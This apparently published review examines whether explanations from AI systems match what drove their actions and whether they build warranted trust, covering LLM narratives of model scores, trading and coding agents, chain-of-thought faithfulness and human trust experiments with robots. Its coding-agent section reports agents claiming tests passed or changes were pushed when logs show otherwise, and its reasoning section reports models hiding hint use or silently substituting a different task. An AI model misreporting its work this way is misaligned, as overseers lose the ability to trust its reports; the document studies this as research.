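Errors of direction matter most, because they turn a point in someone's favour into a point against them. If these errors occurred independently, about 4% of narratives from claude-sonnet-4-6 and about 64% of those from gpt-4o-mini would contain at least one.

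The errors were systematic. In 86% of the cases where the language model got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, saying that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Sometimes all three inputs favoured the person, so none of them could justify the decision. In such cases, two of the models told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. These sentences sound plausible, which is why the language models wrote them and why a reader would have no reason to doubt them.

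These rates measure only whether the prose matches the SHAP scores. The scores may misdescribe the model, so a narrative can match them and still be unfaithful to the model.

Comparable figures for energy controllers are hard to find, but Zhang and Chen publish enough of their material to check by hand. For one forecast of the cooling an office would need, the base value was 1,545. Adding the scores for outdoor temperature (+680), sunshine (+33), room temperature (+19), the thermostat setting (−114) and occupancy (−99) gives a forecast of about 2,065. The language model wrongly wrote that the base value was "the prediction made by the model when considering all the features", although the base value was about a quarter below that prediction. In another passage it described a base value correctly.

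The reason given for cooling the building early came from a different part of the system, a template written by the developers. If the grid's power limit is about to fall and the controller has chosen a temperature below 26 °C, the template reports that the controller cooled the building ahead of the event. On one August afternoon, the limit was due to fall from 5,000 watts to 1,311, and the controller chose 25 °C for the next hour and 26 °C for the hour after. The explanation is probably right, but the template would have produced the same sentence if the controller had picked 25 °C for some other reason. An engineer could check by running the controller again with the limit left at 5,000 watts and seeing whether it still chose 25 °C. This would be quick, since the controller compares only 25 combinations of temperatures and took about four seconds per decision.

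### Language models that describe an action

A language model can also explain another system's action without any scores. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways. Developers can give the language model a description of the situation and the action, but it then has to guess the reason. Or they can approximate the system's policy with a decision tree and give the language model the branch that leads to the action. The branch contains the specific conditions for the tree's choice, but the policy itself may have responded to something else.

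When the language model is itself the controller, it produces both the action and the explanation, but the two can still disagree. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, had five language models control a heater and a fan in a box about half a metre wide. Every minute, the model received the temperatures and returned two settings and a short explanation. The smallest model consistently confused the effects of the two devices, for instance claiming that the fan would warm the box. The two smallest sometimes explained correctly that no action was needed and then switched the fan on. The two largest always acted in line with their explanations, and the better of them kept the temperature within 0.09 °C of the target on average.

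Østensen and colleagues rated the explanations qualitatively and did not count errors. They also acknowledge that a coherent explanation may not reflect how the model chose the setting. A model that had learned to copy good control sequences could add a correct explanation of the physics to each one.

Operators of power grids face worse errors. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that assesses new connections to a grid. When someone asked how much load one point in a standard test network could take, the language model answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers now send such questions straight to the calculation and scan the answers for numbers that lack a source. This works for numbers, but such a scan can't detect an unsupported explanation.

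Two other energy tests measure related abilities. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) tests language models on power-system engineering, including 40 questions about how a network is connected and 40 numerical ones, with a 2% tolerance for operating values. It also tests whether they notice false premises and admit when they lack information. *From inconsistency to decision* (2026) scores answers about battery storage on whether they match the recorded data and describe the underlying mechanisms correctly. An answer could meet all these criteria and still give the wrong reason for a controller's decision, so neither test provides an error rate for explanations of control.

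Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and cooling. They judged none ready for industry adoption, and only four had reached the pilot stage. They warn that in this field "plausibility is not an adequate success criterion".

### Trading agents with a false picture of their own account

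Trading agents built on language models read prices and news, reason in writing and place orders. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of agent on American share prices from one October. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools at each step, while a "procedural" one went through fixed stages. Each started with $5,000 and could choose from about 100 stocks. The researchers corrupted one component at a time (the news, the price data, the instructions or the agent's record of its holdings) and compared the result with an uncorrupted run.

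In the false-holdings case, the corrupted record always showed that the adaptive agent held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. An explanation like "Bought because the portfolio has none of this stock" would have accurately described the agent's reasoning but misstated what the account held. The agent's return for the month still went up, from 7.8% to 9.8%, because it had concentrated its money in fewer shares during a good month. The procedural agent's record always showed shares available to sell, so it kept selling until it owed a large number of shares in a rising market, and it lost about 61%.

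In another run, with false prices, the adaptive agent sold everything one day and reasoned the next day as if it still held nine Apple shares. Anyone who compared its reasoning with the trade log would have caught this error at once.

In its subtitle, *TradeTrap* raises the question of whether such agents are "Truly Reliable and Faithful", but its nine measures cover only return, risk and how the agent spreads its money. The framework records the agents' written reasoning but does not score whether the stated reasons drove the trades, so it gives no rate of unfaithful explanations. It does show that a trader who reads an agent's reasons needs the broker's records to check them against.

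### What coding agents leave out of their reports

The largest comparison of systems' accounts with records of their actions comes from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 real sessions in which developers gave work in their own projects to a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file). An agent often states a plan at the start of a session and writes a report at the end, while separate software records the tool calls.

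Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first matched each claim in a report to an action in the log. On average, 90.6% of a session's actions matched no claim. They then gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items. They did not test human readers on this task.

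Leaving out actions doesn't make a report false. The typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. More worryingly, thin reports were not a useful warning of problems. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Agents also dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, which raises the question of whether the report then describes the plan or the work. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The share of the report that fits inside another sequence *X* is

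C(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*) / (length of *R*),

and the drift towards the plan, which they call repair, is

Rep = C(*R*, *P*) − C(*R*, *L*).

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. It then reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps fit the plan, so C(*R*, *P*) is 1. Only the edit fits the log, so C(*R*, *L*) is 0.5 and the drift is +0.5.

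Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But drift rose as the work departed from the plan. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in order, from 0 to 1. Each 0.1 rise in divergence went with a rise of about 0.08 in drift (a slope of 0.771). At the highest divergence, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the work done.

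Some of that slope is built into the formula. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. Drift then can't be above zero, whatever the agent wrote. Drift would therefore rise somewhat with divergence even if the reports were written at random. The positive values at high divergence are better evidence, since the formula doesn't guarantee them. Comparing these results with those from reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the slope is real.

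One of the study's two validation checks failed. A language model had judged whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. A human coder then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's judgments. The two agreed on 56%, little better than chance given the base rates (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language model accepted 67% of the claims and the human accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the language model's finding that 35% of all claims lacked support. The omission figure still holds, because accepting claims too readily makes reports look more complete than they are. The other check, on how well a language model extracted plans from the agents' text, passed.

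The human coder's examples include a report that read "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent searched the test files but never ran them. Another report contained a claim that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push.

All of this evidence comes from coding agents, and one product, Claude Code, accounts for 83% of the sessions. A report on an afternoon's programming can also omit far more than a message about one turn of a robot. The results would apply more directly to a robot's summary of a night's patrol or a trading agent's quarterly letter to a client.

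### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like better evidence than a report written afterwards because it can influence the action, but it can leave out what changed the answer. A common test puts a hint in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint affected it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 research on models trained to reason. When these models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time, though the rest of the reasoning may be accurate.

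The newest papers examine when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and finds that the result depends on the difficulty of the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem needs more computation and when they have been trained specifically for reasoning. Large models without that training tend to bypass their written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the wording and position of a prompt also affect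 how faithful the reasoning is.

If this carries over to machines, reasoning about a difficult battery schedule would be better evidence than reasoning about whether to stop for a drum, because a model could decide whether to stop without writing anything. Unfortunately, operators and householders mostly see short messages about simple actions.

Training can also teach a model to write reasons that sound acceptable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where safety training led models to depart from their assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but it had replaced the task with a safety assessment, which a reader could notice only by checking the original instruction. However, models that reasoned explicitly towards doing the task faithfully almost always did it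 faithfully.

Buyers can't easily look up how a given model performs on faithfulness tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. One outside group has tested 18 leading models the same way, which shows that a common test is possible.

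### Accurate accounts that don't help

The argument from reasons requires fidelity, but a narrative that passed all of these checks would establish only the first of the argument's four steps. The longest comparisons in the robot experiment came straight from the ontology, but an average one would take 12 minutes to listen to at a normal speaking pace, and nobody on a factory floor would listen for that long.

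One way to test whether an explanation is useful is to ask readers to predict what the system will do in a new case. Researchers call this simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks for predictions before and after readers see the explanations, to account for what they could have guessed without them. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) found that success depends on the task. Language models' explanations let people reliably predict how the models would summarise news, but not what medical suggestions they would make.

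According to research cited in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a model's own written reasoning helps much more with prediction than attribution scores put into words. But unlike the scores, the reasoning doesn't come with a table to check the words against. Studies with people are also slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of a human reader. The same paper warns that these models can predict the answer without using the explanation, in which case the test doesn't show what a person would have learned from it.

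## Experiments that ask people how much they trust a system

When researchers test explanations on people, they usually ask them how much they trust the system. Participants watch a robot or a program, or work with it, some with explanations and some without, and then fill in a questionnaire. If the group with explanations gives higher scores, the researchers conclude that explanations build trust. Most studies in the field work this way, according to Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*

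In a typical questionnaire, people rate statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One popular scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), covers whether people feel confident in the system and find it predictable, reliable, safe and efficient. The paper warns that the scale assumes considerable experience with the system, so it suits people who have used the system for a while better than people who have just seen their first explanation. Most participants in these experiments had known the system for less than an hour, and some had only read about it.

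### Experiments in which trust rose

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps and showed videos of it to 150 people in five equal groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle in one video and fail to open the same bottle in another. Three groups also saw panels that changed as the robot worked, showing its planned steps, the forces on its gripper, or both. Another group read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle, and afterward predicted its next actions in a new video without explanations.

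| What the group saw | Average trust | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48% |
| Video and planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Video and gripper forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Video and both panels | 82.6 | 64% |
| Video and written summary | 70.1 | 59% |

Seeing the planned steps, with or without the forces, raised trust by 10 or 11 points, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The written summary, the closest thing here to an explanation narrative, didn't raise trust, although its readers predicted the robot's actions better than people who saw only the video. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that watching each step gives people a sense that the robot is making rational decisions.

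The evidence that the panels affected trust is weaker than the evidence that they improved prediction. If the panels had no effect, differences in trust as large as these would arise by chance about 2 or 3 times in 100 (p-values of 0.019 and 0.027). But five groups allow ten comparisons, and a strict correction for making that many would require a p-value below 0.005. The gains in prediction from the same two panels meet that threshold.

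*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) did include a narrative. Its 18 participants watched agents play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in lines on a board while avoiding enemies. One group's interface graphed how well the agent judged its prospects and how closely the game resembled its training, with sentences below interpreting the graph. It also had a "what if" panel showing how the agent would do if the board changed.

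Trust averaged 3.32 out of 5 with this interface and 2.60 without it. Druce and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in their abstract, but in their results section they give a p-value of 0.058 and call the difference not significant. That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that explanations lower trust. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

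The two groups' scores for user acceptance did differ significantly, at 4.02 against 2.67. However, people were asked whether the interface helped them understand how the player would perform in different game conditions, and only the explanation interface had a panel about different conditions. The group with explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five.

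*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) reports a much larger effect. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one action instead of another. Chen and colleagues showed 100 online participants a robot's route on three grid maps, each with seven kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation accounted for about 38% of the variation in trust ratings (*F*(6, 2093) = 211.6). But participants were rating their trust that the explanation was correct, and one of the seven kinds was no explanation at all. That condition was almost certain to score low, which probably produced much of the effect.

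The comparisons between actual explanations are more useful. People trusted "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" more than the same sentence without the reason. Saying that the move left the most flexible future route barely increased trust. People trusted a longer text that gave both reasons, but only for the squares where the choice mattered, less than the short sentence about the shortest route. They also trusted a list of every move more than a list of the important ones, though the extra moves gave no further support for the route. Every route in the experiment was the best available, so it did not test whether people would distrust a bad one.

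### Trust after a refusal

Explanations may matter more when a robot has just let someone down. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and for 30 seconds it refused to come. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building, which it was doing in both versions. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 repeatedly during the game.

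| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Helping someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the gap at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). On a 20-question trust scale that players filled in before and after the game, however, scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 points in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues count this as support for explanations because only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant. But the two falls differ by about half a point, which is not evidence that the explanation made a difference.

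The recovery in the shorter ratings is still one of the better cases for explanations. The reason was true, and it told players something about the robot's priorities that they couldn't see. However, "I'm busy" is a rather rude reply to someone facing a fire, so rudeness may explain some of the difference. The experiment also didn't test a robot that gave the same excuse while doing nothing useful.

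### Satisfaction with a robot guide dog

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested spoken explanations from a four-legged robot that guides blind people. A language model turned camera data and, in some versions, the planned route into comments of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right." Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. Each person made six trips along a hallway and rated the explanations and the robot after each trip.

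Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot had a remarkably high correlation of 0.949, out of a maximum of 1. But every test trip included explanations, so this doesn't show that they increased trust. The correlation could be high partly because people who give generous marks give them on both questionnaires, and because the trust questionnaire included questions about how well the robot communicated.

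Trust was highest, at 3.81 out of 5, when the robot described both obstacles and its route every three seconds. It was 3.49 when the robot commented every two seconds, using more camera frames, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In both of these versions, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Some participants also had minor collisions with walls or beams that the robot's software couldn't detect.

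Even so, both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite way of speaking made it more trustworthy, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". Their trust rested on the style of the messages, but a language model with an eight-word limit has little room to express doubt, so it may sound just as definite about a turn that doesn't exist.

### Experiments in which trust didn't rise

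If the argument from reasons is right, people who understand a good system better will trust it more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020) tested this with 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. Some received causal explanations, which link an action to its effects and then to a goal. For example, the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because it needed more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

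People with these explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 when they predicted what the agent would do next, compared with 8.5 for people without explanations. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, because that answer earned half marks, so the group without explanations had learned very little. The explanations clearly helped people predict the agent, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the trust questions about confidence, predictability, reliability and safety.

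Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, participants were correct not to raise their trust, and the explanations worked as they should. But nobody can tell from the scores whether it is right, because the experiment didn't establish how much trust the agent deserved.

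Too much explanation may even put people off. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. His agents used the belief-desire-intention design, so software could derive their reasons from stored goals and conditions. In one of his examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The contrastive explanation, which answers why the agent took its own card and not someone else's, needs only two.

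Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, the median trust score for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full explanations and 3.33 with no explanation. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.17 and 3.5. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems, but neither kind of explanation did significantly better than none. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

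Comparison with the group that received no explanations suggests that full explanations may lower trust and that contrastive explanations avoid this loss. A designer who compared only the two kinds of explanation would instead conclude that contrastive explanations build trust.

### Higher trust in systems that fail

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, studied a situation very like the substation robot's. Their 238 participants watched videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station, which completed two missions and failed five. After each video, the robot explained in words what went wrong, the events leading up to it, the cause (such as a low battery), or some combination of these, depending on the group. A comparison group read only the robot's goal. Participants identified the fault before and after reading, and rated their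 confidence each time.

| Contents of the explanation | Better at identifying the fault | More confident | More trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | No | No | No |
| What went wrong and the cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| What went wrong and earlier events | No | Yes | No |
| What went wrong, earlier events and the cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each "yes" means a significant difference from the comparison group. Adding the earlier events helped only when the explanation also gave the cause. Without the cause, the earlier events made people more confident in their diagnosis but no more accurate. An operator who reads "I set off, slowed down and stopped" may feel ready to send a repair crew without knowing what needs repairing.

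The fullest explanations raised trust in a robot that had failed in five of its seven missions. This could be sensible, since an operator can recharge the battery and may then rely on the robot again, or a mistake if the robot will keep running out of power. Robb and colleagues stress that trust should be appropriate, but their questionnaire measured only the level of trust.

The same puzzle arises in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025). Seventy participants watched agents try to make coffee in a game-like kitchen after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. The agents had learned in a kitchen that never changed, and they failed in all four scenarios. One group also saw pictures of what the agent had expected to find, and identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the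 others and about 6% for random guessing. This group also reported significantly more trust than the others (p ≈ 0.034).

The people who best understood why the agent couldn't cope with a changed kitchen trusted it more. They may have reasoned that it would work well if nobody moved anything. They may also have been rating the helpful pictures instead of the agent, since one questionnaire statement was "I am wary of the tool." Druce and colleagues had likewise found that removing a single enemy from the game made an agent play much worse, and they built their explanations partly to reveal such weaknesses. A reader who took that information seriously might well have trusted the agent less, but in the experiment this would have counted as a failure of the explanations.

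### Why a higher score is not evidence of justified trust

Miller's first objection to these experiments is that researchers usually don't know whether participants should trust the system. In the bottle-opening experiment, the ratings can be read loosely as estimates of how often the robot succeeds, and the panels raised them from 72% to 82%. That change brought people closer to the truth if the robot opens such bottles nine times in ten, but further from it if the robot opens them half the time, as in the two videos. Edmonds and colleagues had measured the robot's success over 31 attempts at each bottle, but they didn't compare the ratings with those results.

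Trust ratings could match a system's true success rate by luck. To find out whether trust depends on how well a system performs, researchers need to show people both good and bad performance, as in experiments that vary whether the robot is right.

Questionnaire answers also reflect things that have little to do with the system. All of Druce and colleagues' statements were favourable, so a person who tends to agree with any statement would appear trusting. In Winikoff's experiment, people who trusted technology in general gave higher scores to both the pancake robot and the drone. He also measured trust in two ways, with a single question after each scenario and a longer questionnaire after each system. Of the 131 people who had passed his attention checks, he excluded 27 because their answers on the two measures differed by at least two points out of ten. Excluding them makes the data more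 consistent, but it also hides how much a person's answers about trust can vary.

### What people report and what they do

Miller's second objection is that questionnaires measure how much people think they trust a system, not the trust they demonstrate. *Examining correlation between trust and transparency with explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) measured demonstrated trust by how far a model's output changed people's decisions. A more transparent model influenced decisions more, even when its results were completely wrong. Answers to a standard trust questionnaire did not match this influence.

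*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 298 of them. Participants imagined working in a student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI advised them, correctly in 11 cases and wrongly in four. Some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. Nobody learned whether a decision was right until the end.

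Reported trust was only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the AI. The correlation was 0.25, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.35, so trust scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust had the same correlation with how often people changed their minds when the AI disagreed with their first answer. People who thought they knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI but relied on it no less.

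The correlation of 0.25 between trust and reliance may be weak partly because the test was short. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI in each case, chance alone could give their agreement rates over 15 cases a standard deviation of about 0.11, close to the observed 0.125. Fifteen decisions are therefore a noisy measure of how much someone tends to rely on the AI, and noise lowers a correlation. The true correlation could be considerably stronger, but a trust score would still be a poor substitute for observing what people do.

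Spillner and colleagues found that the effect of explanations on reported trust depended on when people saw the advice. In groups that answered once before receiving the advice and again afterwards, reported trust was slightly higher with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). In groups that saw the advice immediately, it was slightly lower with explanations (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no significant overall effect on trust or on how often people accepted wrong advice. A researcher who used only one of these procedures could have reported that explanations raise or lower trust, depending on which one they used.

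The explanations in this experiment came from simple rules and the AI's errors were random, so participants couldn't have used the explanations to learn when the AI tends to fail. The experiment is better evidence about questionnaires than about what a good explanation can do.

### The case for asking anyway

Reported trust may still matter for whether people use a system. Spillner and colleagues advise developers to measure behaviour if they mainly want people and AI to work well together, and to ask for people's views as well if they care about acceptability. A person who follows an AI's advice at work but dislikes it may stop using the AI once they have the choice.

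Only about 2% of blind and visually impaired people have access to a guide dog, because the dogs are expensive to train and have short working lives. A robot guide dog could help many of the others, but only if they are willing to follow it. If the robot is safe but people are afraid of it, an explanation that raises their trust helps them, even if its confident tone is what persuades them.

This defence depends on separate evidence that the system is good, because the same confident voice would also persuade people to follow a robot that leads them into a beam. It also assumes that trust scores predict adoption, which these experiments didn't test. The firefighters in Webb and colleagues' game had to use the robot for some fires regardless of what they thought of it, and Winikoff's participants never met the robot that made the pancakes. A decision to pay for a system's advice would be closer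 to adoption than a score on a five-point scale.

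## Experiments with robots and vehicles that make mistakes

In other experiments, researchers build faults into the system, so they know how much trust it deserves and can count how many of its right and wrong decisions people accept.

### Explaining errors before they happen

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who received this explanation also relied on the aid more.

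Some of the distrust was probably an overreaction. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang and Searle (2021) found that failures changed people's trust in an automated system more than successes did as they adjusted it after each interaction. Someone who has just seen a good aid miss a soldier may therefore trust it less than its record warrants, and an explanation can correct this.

However, trust in the aid also rose when it wasn't justified. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, point out that the explanation came before the task began and worked more or less as an excuse for an unreliable aid. Such a general explanation applies equally to right and wrong verdicts, so people can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. It would help only if they could recognise the cause of the error in a particular slide, such as a shadow shaped like a man.

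### Sentences taken from a robot's decision model

In Wang and colleagues' online game, a player and a robot search the buildings of a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a sensor for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for picking up conversations. It then calls the building safe or dangerous, and the researchers wanted it to explain each verdict as it gave it. The player then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds. If the player enters a dangerous building without the gear, their character dies and the team has to search the whole town again.

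The robot's software solves a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a standard model for acting on incomplete information. The robot can't directly observe whether a building is dangerous, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities with every sensor reading. It then works out the likely results of each verdict and chooses the verdict with the highest expected reward, weighing the player's health against lost time. Templates turn the parts of this model into sentences.

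| Part of the model | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|
| Chosen verdict | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief about the danger | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Likely outcomes | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Sensor readings | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Accuracy of the sensors | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
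| Goals | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The numbers in these sentences are the ones the robot used. For the chance of injury, the software computes

P(injury) = Σ *b*(*s*) × P(injury in situation *s* without gear),

where *b*(*s*) is the probability that the robot assigns to situation *s*. If it sees a 33% chance of chemicals that would certainly injure an unprotected person, and no other danger, the sentence gives the figure 33%.

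A stated confidence can warn of an error because a broken sensor will sometimes disagree with a working one. In an invented set of 300 buildings, 100 contain gunmen. The camera misses the gunmen in 30 of those 100 and never reports gunmen who aren't there. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of the buildings with gunmen and 20% of the others. The camera therefore reports no gunmen in 230 buildings, which divide up as follows:

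| What the microphone picks up | No gunmen | Gunmen the camera missed | Chance that the building is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly talk | 160 | 6 | 96% |
| Suspicious talk | 40 | 24 | 63% |

If the robot calls all 230 buildings safe, it is wrong about 30 of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people might learn to put on gear whenever the robot's confidence is below 75%. A player who follows this rule survives 24 of the 30 errors but puts on gear unnecessarily 40 times. The robot reports 96% confidence for the other six errors, so the player gets no warning.

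### Which messages helped people catch errors

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), the fullest account of the experiment, analyses data from 202 people recruited online. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings with the same robot. Some had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it wrongly called about one building in six safe. Players learned whether the robot was right as soon as they entered a building.

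The robot gave its verdict alone, with its confidence, or with readings from two or all three of its sensors. These results are for the faulty robot.

| Message | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52% | 4.31 |
| Weapons sensor and camera | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43% | 4.28 |
| All three sensors | 81.5% | 87.0% | 94% | 6.07 |
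| Confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97% | 6.15 |

A player who followed every verdict would have been right about 83% of the time. People who saw only the verdict did worse than that, and people who saw the robot's confidence or all three readings did better.

Wang and colleagues don't report right and wrong verdicts separately, but their averages allow an estimate. Let *q* be the share of verdicts that are wrong and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that people follow. Following a wrong verdict raises the share followed but not the share correct, and rejecting one does the reverse. Therefore

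share followed − share correct = *q* × (2*b* − 1).

With *q* at one in six, this gives *b*, and the share of right verdicts followed can then be worked out from the total.

| Message from the faulty robot | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| Weapons sensor and camera | 81% | 59% |
| All three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

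These figures are rough, because players who died searched the town again and may have received a different share of wrong verdicts. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which reanalysed the data, puts the faulty robot's error rate at 20%. But using that rate changes none of the estimates by more than four points.

In the last two rows, people accepted more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones, as a designer should hope.

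The two-sensor message failed even though it reported the evidence behind the robot's verdict. Wang and colleagues describe the weapons sensor and the camera as the only sensors the robot's software used in that version. Players may well have worked out that the camera was broken, but a broken camera's failure to detect gunmen doesn't show whether there are any inside. The microphone gave players a second source to compare with the camera. This result fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people check the answer, and it counts against the idea that true reasons are enough. The comparison is imperfect because the two-sensor message was also longer and included a recommendation about the gear.

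A more serious weakness is that people weren't randomly assigned to get a helpful message or not. Wang and colleagues tested the verdict-only and two-sensor messages first, found almost no difference, and then designed the other two messages and tested them on new recruits. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If people who were doing badly were more likely to give up, excluding them would make the explanations look more effective than they were.

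The missing participants probably don't account for the whole result. Wang and colleagues assigned 25 people to the faulty robot that stated its confidence and analysed 19 of them. Even if the other six had failed every mission, the group would have completed about 74% of its missions, well above the 52% in the verdict-only group.

### Equal trust in unequal robots

Explanations helped people tell the faulty robot's good verdicts from its bad ones, but removed the difference in trust between that robot and a perfect one. Without explanations, people gave the perfect robot a trust score of 6.39 and the faulty one 4.31. When both robots stated their confidence, the scores were 6.18 and 6.15.

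Wang and colleagues defend the higher score by arguing that a robot that gives useful warnings is more useful than one that doesn't. This is fair from the perspective of someone who already works with the robot. But a company choosing between the two robots by its employees' trust scores would not know that one had a broken camera.

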